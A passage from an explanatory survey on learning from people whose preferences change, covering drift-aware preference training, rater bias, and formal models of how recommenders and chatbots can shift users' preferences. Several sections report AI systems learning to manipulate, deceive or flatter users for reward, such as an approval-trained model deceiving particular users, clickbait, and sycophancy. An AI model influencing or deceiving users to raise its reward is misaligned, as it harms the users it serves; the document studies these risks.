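Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this idea to language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it treats the language model's own probabilities as a measure of reward. If π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, and π_ref is the model before this training, the implied reward is

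r̂(x, a) = τ · ln(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)),

apart from a term that is the same for every answer to x. The setting τ controls how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. Son and colleagues' version, *non-stationary* DPO, minimises

−Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · ln σ(r̂(x_i, a_i) − r̂(x_i, a′_i)),

where a_i is the preferred answer in pair i, a′_i is the rejected one, t_i is the time step of the comparison and T is the present. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The discount applies to time steps, each of which can contain many comparisons. In one experiment with 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, a γ of 0.95 kept about 2,000 comparisons' worth.

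The best γ depends on how much preferences change. Son and colleagues assume a limit B, the *variation budget*, on the total distance that θ moves:

Σ_t ‖θ_t+1 − θ_t‖ ≤ B.

The person can spend this budget on one sudden change or many small ones. If θ has d components, the theory recommends γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so more change calls for faster forgetting. For a simplified class of models and n comparisons spread fairly evenly over time, they prove that the regret at time T is at most of the order of

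d · √B · n^(−1/4),

apart from logarithmic factors. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving that bound takes four times as much data, whereas halving the bound for drifting preferences takes sixteen times as much. The extra data has to come from a longer history, and much of a long history is out of date. The recommended γ also requires knowing B in advance, which nobody does for real people.

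The exact value of γ didn't matter much in a small simulation where θ moved gradually during the middle third of the data. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this case, but any value from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%. A sliding window did about as well once training had finished, provided it covered only the period after the change.

Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of artificial drift:

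- **Survey answers that shifted from one country's to another's.** The labels began with American opinions and moved gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help ordinary DPO much.
- **A sudden switch between two automatic judges.** When the switch came late and the judges disagreed on most pairs, the new method's lead reached about 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.
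- **A gradual move from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety.** The new method led by more than 10 points.

It also matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. But nobody in these experiments changed their mind. The researchers created the drift themselves, so they knew that the later labels were the right ones.

Data from real users are harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeatedly retraining chatbots already in use. Reward models trained on earlier comparisons predicted only about 55–60% of the preferences in later batches of static chats and 50–55% in later batches of interactive ones. Guessing would get 50%. The labels from different periods didn't conflict, and combining them worked well, so the low accuracy, though it looks like drift, seems to come from differences in what the batches covered. If so, discounting the old batches would have thrown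 away useful data.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Down-weighting also forgets everything at the same rate. A user who once wanted short, formal answers may start wanting long ones but still want them formal. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose forgetting only the part that has changed. Their system picks one of several language models' answers for each user and sees a rating only for that answer. It tracks its uncertainty about each feature of its predictions. When a rating differs from the system's prediction by more than that user's recent average error, the system becomes less certain about the features involved and tries more alternatives there. Its confidence about everything else stays the same.

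In tests on ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated shifts in preference, the system beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it matched a system that never explores.

*PREFER* (2026) studies personalised summaries of reviews. When a simulated reader's interest moved from one topic to another, the system's estimates of that interest lagged because it learns only from feedback on what it has already shown. A version that explored by choosing its material partly at random recovered better than one that didn't.

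The system in *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) infers users' satisfaction from their ordinary replies and mixes old data with new so that it doesn't forget too much. The system in *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) maintains a probability distribution over how much someone currently cares about each of several goals, instead of a single best guess.

### When the person knows each new preference

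All of these systems have to detect changes in preferences from the outside. In the online assistance game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analysed, the human always knows the current θ and can signal it. The assistant therefore has to learn what the signals mean, and old data about those meanings can stay useful. If pressing the red button meant "coffee" last month, it can still mean "coffee" even if the person's taste has changed often since.

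They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α · max Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r_t.

Here π_H is a rule that turns each θ into a human action, π_A is a rule that turns each human action into a reply, and r_t is the reward the pair received in round t. The maximum is over all fixed pairs of rules, chosen with full knowledge of every θ_t. The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the limit for efficient algorithms.

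Suppose someone wants coffee on 50% of days, tea on 30% and juice on 20%, but has only two buttons. The best fixed rules use one button for coffee and the other for tea, and so succeed on 80% of days. The guaranteed long-run success rate is 63% of that, or about 51% of days, which is hardly better than serving coffee every day. This is the worst case, so a real pair may do much better.

The 63% limit exists because choosing what the buttons should do is hard. Each button produces one reply, which satisfies some of the person's possible preferences. Picking a few replies that together satisfy as many preferences as possible is a version of *maximum coverage*, a problem known to be hard.

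The guarantee relies on the human changing their signalling rule only rarely and the assistant adapting quickly when it changes. Total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing new rules, regret grows roughly as √T, which is 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds.

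This model treats preferences caused by a bad day like any others. If the person slept badly and wants coffee, then θ is coffee that day and the assistant should serve it. That is fine for drinks, but few people would want kidneys allocated according to a tired doctor's mood.

### Asking again later

Another approach is to ask people to reconsider their ratings. Companies usually collect ratings of a chatbot's answer straight after the conversation, before the user has acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. If the user later opens an email that closely matches the conversation, such as a hotel booking, the extension shows them the old answer and asks them to rate it again.

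Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of five reported dimensions with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), so this is weak evidence that people generally become more critical. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice.

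The interviews are more informative because they show why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. This person had wanted accurate information all along, so the lower rating came from learning that the answer was wrong, not from a change in values. Another became more critical of the chatbot's flattery because the repeated surveys drew attention to it, which means that asking people again can change the judgement it is meant to measure.

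### Checking the raters

Some proposals look instead at the conditions in which people give their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stress could distort the preferences that paid raters report when they compare chatbot answers. A rater who has spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm might, for example, start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it isn't clear how far these raters work under the same conditions.

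If the effect exists, hiring more raters won't remove it, because a larger sample averages out only random errors. Suppose rested raters prefer answer A to answer B half the time. If 20% of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer A, the overall share of ratings favoring A becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53, however many ratings the company collects.

Training can then amplify the error. A shift from 50% to 53% raises A's learned reward relative to B's by about 0.12. In the idealised version of the usual training method, this multiplies the odds that the model gives answer A by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

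Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session, whether they shift after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters' preferences shift together when their working conditions change. An auditor would have to rule out other causes, such as new instructions or a different mix of prompts. Some of these checks need records of individual raters, which companies rarely publish.

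### A considered change or a bad day?

Two people in the kidney study could both weigh all eight features in the first session and consider only years of life gained by the last. One has decided on reflection that nothing else should matter, while the other is tired of the survey and wants to finish quickly. If they give the same answers at the same times, a learner given only choices and dates has to treat them alike, even though it should adopt the first person's new rule and ignore the second's.

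Keswani and colleagues face this problem with their real participants. Those who simplified their rules may have been working out what they believed or saving effort. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more choices alone wouldn't determine which. The change might even come from the assistant.

Down-weighting can partly separate bad days from considered changes, because considered changes tend to last longer. With a γ of 0.95, the tea drinker's assistant ignores a single odd day, or even a week of them. But it also takes two weeks to follow a sincere switch to coffee, because γ sets how long *any* new pattern must last before the learner follows it. Selective forgetting doesn't help with this either, since a bad mood can produce ratings just as surprising as a change of mind.

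Waiting also fails when the bad state lasts. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted for months, and a rater may work under stress for an entire contract. And some decisions can't wait two weeks for the pattern to become clear.

A researcher could learn more by repeating the comparisons when the participants are rested, asking for their reasons, or showing them their conflicting answers and asking which they stand by. If the tired participant went back to weighing all eight features after sleeping, fatigue probably caused the simpler rule. This test assumes that people judge better when they are rested, which few people would dispute. Grief is a harder case. Someone whose mother has just died waiting for a kidney may suddenly give much more weight to time on the waiting list, and even they may not know whether grief has distorted their judgement or improved it.

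## How an assistant can change the preferences it is meant to serve

An assistant can make someone more satisfied by giving them what they want, or by getting them to want something that is easier to provide. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and goes along with the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

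If Alice's preferences respond to what the assistant does, they are part of the environment, and training favours changes to the environment that increase the reward. The assistant can therefore learn to manipulate her without anyone programming it to.

### The Dynamic Reward MDP

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a rule for how the world changes, and a single reward function. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change too. It has five parts:

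- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the reward parameters that the person could come to have;
- A, the actions open to the machine;
- T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, m_t), the joint probability of the next state and the next preferences;
- R_θ(s_t, m_t, s_t+1), a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

Unlike in CIRL, the human in this model takes no actions. The model also assumes that the designer knows every R_θ and how θ changes, so any remaining difficulty doesn't come from ignorance about the person.

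Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole "cognitive state", which can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They define R_θ informally as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person now. Such methods pick up beliefs and moods along with tastes, so if a friend tells you that the milk has gone off, your θ may change even though your tastes have not.

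Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person has different preferences. This is realistic, since a sober person can have firm views about how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk. A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of Σ_t R_θ(s_t, m_t, s_t+1), with the same θ throughout.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues need something to compare the machine with. They use an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Under this policy, the person's preferences θ_0, θ_1, θ_2 and so on follow some probability distribution, called the *natural reward evolution*. A policy π influences the person if

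P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop),

where H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the machine adds up reward. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

This definition includes good influence, such as a tutor's, and keeping someone from changing when they otherwise would have. It also includes side effects. If a designer rewards a machine only for acting unpredictably, and its random actions happen to change people's tastes, this counts as an incentive to influence, even though the change doesn't increase the machine's reward. Some earlier definitions would have excluded this case, but accidental influence can be as harmful as deliberate influence.

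### Bob's preferences as an investment

The simplest example of an incentive to influence is Bob, who would want conspiracy theories only if he came to believe them. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy videos or does nothing. He has the influenced preferences after it shows him the videos, and his natural ones after it does nothing. As before, with his natural preferences he scores the videos at −100 and being left alone at 10. With the influenced ones, he scores the videos at 100 and being left alone at −100.

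No policy is best for both Bobs, which is what makes the problem normatively ambiguous. One appealing way to choose between their scores is to let whoever lives through a moment be the one to judge it. This gives the *real-time objective*:

U_RT = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, m_t, s_t+1).

If the system always shows the videos, the first step scores −100 and each of the other H − 1 steps scores 100, which totals 100(H − 2). Doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, the videos score 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the videos score 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. This objective therefore favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist over any horizon of three or more steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. The same would be true if being left alone were worth nothing to him.

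Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time objective. Their reward is usually engagement, such as a click, which reflects what the user wants at that moment. If a recommendation changes the user in a way that leads to more clicks later, the system earns more reward, regardless of what the user would have thought of the change beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example from *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human prefers carrying finished soups to putting onions in the pot, but comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and only one delivery, so a person who loves handling onions can do what they enjoy more often. A robot that maximises the human's real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the human gives up on delivering soups and starts handling onions.

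Adjusting Bob's ratings doesn't solve the problem, because both versions of him can do it. If the natural Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first video at −1,000 or lower, enough to outweigh the later rewards. The influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to make the videos worthwhile again, and the natural Bob could respond. Carroll and colleagues compare this back-and-forth to strategic voting, and it has no natural stopping point. The real-time objective also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is hard to check.

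This assumption can cause trouble even when the person's different selves agree. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being flattered at 0. Flattery puts them in a mood where they rate everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and flattery gets 20. In both moods they would prefer not to be flattered. But over ten steps, leaving them alone earns a total of 50, while flattering them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the flattery keeps their ratings high.

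If the ratings measure happiness on a common scale, there is a case for the flattery, since the person really is happier. But if the ratings are only the output of a reward-learning method, the extra 20 points may mean only that the person now uses higher numbers. Carroll and colleagues would respect the judgement that both selves share.

### How far ahead the system plans

Bob would be safe from a system that planned only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved that long horizons favour influence in a fairly broad class of cases, where the person has two possible sets of preferences, every action has a predictable result, and the machine can permanently switch the person from one set to the other. If some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the switch than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is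 long enough.

The reason is that the system loses a fixed number of points by making the switch, while its advantage afterwards keeps growing. If it loses C points and then gains g extra points per step, it breaks even after about C/g steps. For example, a system that loses 1,000 points by changing someone's taste in music and then earns one extra point a day breaks even in under three years. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because his old preferences return if the videos stop, but the same reasoning applies to him. It also applies to a tutor who gives a child a lasting love of reading, so the theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad.

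Influencing people can be optimal even at the shortest possible horizon, as the paper illustrates with clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline gets 8 clicks from a group of readers and an honest one gets 6. After the misleading headline, the disappointed readers click only 3 times the next day, whatever headline they see. A system that maximizes clicks over one day chooses clickbait, by 8 to 6, while one that maximizes clicks over two days chooses honest headlines, by 12 to 11. Clickbait is a form of influence because it changes how readers respond to later recommendations.

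A longer horizon can therefore make new kinds of influence possible, since a machine can't carry out a ten-step plan in training episodes that last five steps. It can also allow enough time for the gains from influence to exceed the reward given up to achieve it. And it can expose long-term harms that a system with a shorter horizon would miss, provided that these harms eventually reduce the reward.

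All three appear in another example in the paper. The assistant needs two steps to influence the person and loses 10 points on each. On the steps after that, it earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and eventually starts to lose points. If it leaves the person alone, it earns 1 point per step.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from leaving the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not yet possible) | 1 |
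| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer could avoid it by shortening or lengthening the horizon. But a real system has many possible kinds of influence, each with its own thresholds. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues describe the attempt as successful, but warn that a horizon long enough to eliminate clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to addict its users. It is still unknown whether today's recommendation systems have learned such strategies.

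It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a system picks one video at a time, always choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It seems to plan only one step ahead. But its developers repeatedly deploy it, record how long the sessions last, and retrain it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. YouTube's recommender was optimising session length this way in 2016. In practice, changing content and imperfect predictions may weaken the effect, and nobody has measured by how much.

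Chatbots can influence people in fairly subtle ways within a single step. In the usual form of training on human ratings, each reply earns its own reward, so the horizon is one turn of the conversation. The model can still learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because a reply can win approval by flattering the rater.

### Evidence from simulations

These examples show what an optimal policy would do, but not whether training finds such policies or how easily real people change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already examined the first question in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before deployment. In simulations, recommenders that planned ahead to increase engagement learned to shift users' preferences. A penalty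 for moving preferences away from the changes expected without interference reduced this behaviour, and the recommenders still produced engagement. But the researchers chose the rules for how simulated users changed, so the results can't show how much a real feed changes people.

*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a similar problem with language models. A model that had already gone through safety training was trained further to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward increased, but it also learned to manipulate and deceive particular users. In one example, the model's memory recorded that a user named Pedro was addicted to methamphetamine. This is evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, though a thumbs-up doesn't show that anyone's lasting preferences have changed.

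### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can unintentionally shift someone's values. In a preregistered study (one whose plan is published in advance), 200 US adults each read three real dilemmas. For each one, they wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

The groups' treatment differed only on the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to promote any values or recommend a decision. The control group read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had generated.

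People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to *personal focus* than the control group did. Personal focus combines openness to change with self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, and contrasts with concern for tradition, security and other people's welfare. The difference was 0.31–0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation, and came mainly from self-enhancement. It was similar for all three chatbots. Participants' opinions of their chatbot didn't predict how much their values changed, so asking users whether they trust or like an assistant may be a poor way to detect its influence.

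By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. The study therefore provides no evidence that a single conversation causes lasting change. Psychologists distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular decision. The chatbots seem to have affected only the active values. A temporary effect can still matter, for example when someone is deciding whether to take a job in another city, because they may accept the job before the effect wears off.

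The researchers also checked whether the chatbots made people more alike. They detected no convergence in participants' values or advice, even though the advice kept words and ideas from each person's conversation. People can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. However, the study divided 200 people among four conditions, so it could easily have missed a small convergence.

Other effects have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which chatbots were instructed to change people's moral judgements. Five-minute conversations shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. The effects may have lasted longer because the persuasion was deliberate, or because the experiment measured judgements about particular cases rather than general values.

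### A month of conversations

People often use assistants repeatedly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether talking to an AI about one's feelings changes whom one wants to talk to next time. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. Regardless of their answers, the researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was another participant. The AI and the human were both instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

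Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human. Participants were assigned at random, which matters because people who choose an AI for themselves may already be losing interest in human company.

In a third study, carried out with OpenAI, 981 people were told to talk to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Their preferences for discussing personal issues shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Familiarity with the chatbot alone is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, since people who talked about other things became familiar with it too.

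The month-long study is better evidence of cumulative change than a study of a single conversation, but a shift during a month of daily use may fade after people stop. People also may not act on the preferences they state. For example, someone who now says they would rather confide in an AI may still call their sister when something goes wrong.

It is also unclear whether the participants' underlying values changed. Before their conversations, people in the shorter experiments expected humans to be more supportive but also more judgemental than AI. A participant who had always wanted support without judgement could learn that the AI was more supportive than expected without changing their values. Shi and colleagues suggest that exposure may update people's beliefs about how empathic AI can be. The DR-MDP includes beliefs in θ, so it counts a change in either beliefs or values as influence.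 The two changes should be handled differently, because a person who has learned something true about AI has less reason to want the change undone.

These experiments with people show that conversations with an AI can change θ, at least as measured by a questionnaire, but they didn't test for an incentive, because the chatbots weren't being trained on the results. The simulations show that training can lead an assistant to cause such changes when they increase its reward. A company that trained a companion chatbot to maximise daily use would combine this influence over users with a reward for using it, since a user who prefers confiding in the chatbot will probably come back more often.

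### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, but it isn't obvious what inaction means for many systems, such as a news feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A designer could equally well choose a feed in date order, or no feed at all, as the baseline.

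The assistant "doing nothing" could mean that it never replies to Alice, that nobody built it, or that she uses a competitor's assistant instead. She might develop different eating habits in each case. Advertisements, friends and the price of fast food would also influence her preferences, so even their "natural" course is not necessarily free of manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to specify in practice, but argue that it still helps with theoretical analysis. They add that designers should be especially careful about influence where they can't say what inaction would be. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves open which comparison a designer should make.

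The main result about Bob doesn't depend on the baseline. The real-time objective doesn't include π_noop, so a system with a horizon of ten will show him the videos whichever baseline we choose. The baseline only determines whether we call the outcome influence. Researchers can also avoid having to define "doing nothing" by comparing two specific policies. Rahman and colleagues' control group read text written by AI, so their result concerns what conversation adds to reading, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Everyone in the month-long study talked to an AI, so that study compares one kind of conversation with another.

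The choice of baseline matters more when it is part of the objective. If a designer forbids an assistant to change anyone's preferences from what they would otherwise have been, the assistant's behavior will depend on how the designer defines "otherwise".

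## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Alice told her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for fast food, and now she is asking for some. Refusing would overrule her current request, but complying would make her earlier instruction pointless, because she gave it for exactly this situation.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a similar conflict with more at stake. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them,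 and he asks her to revoke the document.

Most people believe that someone of sound mind can release you from a promise you made to them. If a friend makes you promise never to give them cigarettes and later pleads for one, you may refuse because addiction clouds their judgement. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded, but Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to someone else. On the view Parfit explores, what matters in personal identity is how strongly memory, intention and character connect the parts of a life. These connections come in degrees, and where they are weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The middle-aged husband then can't release her from a promise she made to the young man she married.

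Parfit says only that this view makes such claims more plausible. The view also gives the older man an argument. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, and if so, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away land that would belong to his later self.

Alice's assistant is in the wife's position. If Alice is just hungry, her new request is like the smoker's plea, and the assistant has a good reason to refuse. If she has thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her food, she is more like the Russian, and most people would say she can change her mind. There is also a future Alice, who will have to live with the result. She can't say what she wants yet, and the assistant may affect what she will want.

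### Seven objectives

Carroll and colleagues express each choice of which preferences should count as an objective for a Dynamic Reward MDP. They compare the real-time objective, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, with seven others.

Let R_θ(t) be the score that preferences θ give to step t, and let θ* be one set of preferences that the designer has chosen. Let q_t(θ) be the probability that the person would have preferences θ at step t if the machine had done nothing. With the same scores as before (−100 for conspiracy videos and 10 for being left alone, or 100 and −100 once he is a conspiracy theorist), this is what each objective would have the system do with Bob over ten steps:

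| Objective | What the system maximises | If Bob starts with his natural preferences | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ_t R_θ0(t) | Leave him alone | Show videos throughout |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_θH(t) | Show videos throughout | Show videos throughout |
| Natural shifts | Σ_t Σ_θ q_t(θ) · R_θ(t) | Leave him alone | Show one video, then stop |
| Constrained | Σ_t R_θt(t), without altering how θ develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
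| Myopic | R_θt(t), one step at a time | Leave him alone | Show videos throughout |
| Privileged | Σ_t R_θ*(t) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; every possible Bob must do at least as well as under inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

*Initial reward* scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. It is meant to remove the system's incentive to change what someone wants, since the system will ignore their new wants anyway. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations comes close to this objective. But if Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot with this objective will encourage them, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and loses interest by chance, the system will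 try to revive his interest. Asking Bob again later may not end this lock-in, because by then he may ask for more videos.

An assistant that optimizes initial reward can even change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score his life at −10 at every step. His initial preferences still give that life a high score, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one indefinitely. It would do the same if the −10 were −10,000, because initial reward doesn't include how Derek feels later. Derek did accept the unhappiness in advance, but he accepted it for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

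*Final reward* uses the preferences the person ends up with. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more freedom to influence them than the real-time objective does. Converting Bob yields more reward after one step instead of three, 100 compared with 10, because the converted Bob scores even the first video. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, and this resemblance helps explain sycophancy.

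*Natural shifts* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the machine. This avoids Bob's lock-in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he wants a video at the first step but would naturally have lost interest by the second, so the system shows him one and stops. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant still makes him one. It also treats a person's natural development as the standard even when that development is bad. If a teenager would have drifted into compulsive gambling, this objective increasingly scores steps by a gambler's preferences.

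The *constrained* objective returns to real-time reward but allows only policies under which preferences develop as they would under inaction. This rules out every good influence along with manipulation. A tutor could not give a child a love of reading, and an assistant could not keep the teenager from gambling. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is inaction.

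A *myopic* system considers only the current step, so it can't set out to change Bob's preferences for the sake of later reward. But it still chooses clickbait, which gets the highest immediate reward, and if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it never steers him away from those beliefs. It is also less capable than a system that plans ahead.

With *privileged reward*, the designer decides which preferences are the right ones and uses them throughout. These might be the preferences of Bob before he has seen any videos, of Diana when she is energised and welcomes her trainer's nudges, or of an idealised self, as in coherent extrapolated volition. There is nothing wrong with this if the designer chooses well, but distinguishing Bob's case from Diana's takes a moral judgement. A designer who privileges Derek's ambition will also make him miserable.

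### Giving every self a veto

*ParetoUD* avoids choosing among the selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the total reward that preferences θ would expect from π. In other words, nobody the person could become would rather the machine had done nothing. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. If every possible Alice wants reminders to take her heart medicine, for example, the assistant can remind her. It can also influence her if all of her selves approve.

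Only inaction passes for Bob, though, because his natural self objects to even one video. Diana's trainer has to keep quiet for the same reason. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test and so would probably often be the recommendation in real cases. Inaction can pass without being chosen, since ParetoUD prefers any policy that makes one self better off and none worse off. But such policies become rarer as the number of possible selves grows.

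Some of those selves may exist only if the machine creates them. Suppose a documentary is worth 20 to the natural Bob. The conspiracy theorist scores it at −150 and inaction at −100, so he vetoes it, even if the system does not plan to turn Bob into him. That is a strange reason to deprive Bob of something he would enjoy.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. A designer must either accept a lot of inaction or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

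### A weighted vote

Another option is for the selves to compromise. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the different selves as a group whose members disagree. If u_i(o) is how much self i values outcome o, the value of o to the whole group is

U(o) = Σ_i w_i · u_i(o),

where the weights w_i add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person uses their present beliefs about how likely each possibility is. Here is how this might work for Alice's lunch, with invented numbers:

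| | Weight | Fast food | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Alice, who made the first request | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Present Alice, who is hungry | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Future Alice, looking back tomorrow | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The salad wins narrowly, although present Alice wants fast food and has more weight than either of the others. But if we move a tenth of the total weight from past Alice to present Alice, fast food wins by 5.7 to 4.3. The answer therefore depends on the weights, and the theory requires only that they add up to 1.

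Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares the present self to an officeholder who makes decisions for the whole group and will soon step down. The officeholder may favour their own values a little but owes something to their successors, and perhaps also to predecessors whose sacrifices put them where they are. For example, suppose Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost the desire and is now committed to physics. If friends invite her to join a band, her old ambition alone seems a weak reason to accept. It might be a stronger reason if her younger self had given up a great deal to learn an instrument.

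Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this guidance doesn't go far enough. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to his present self, he will sign up, which seems right. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. If her later values are morally better, perhaps they should count for more. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but only by relying on a moral judgement about the two selves. Burri recommends the book anyway and doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

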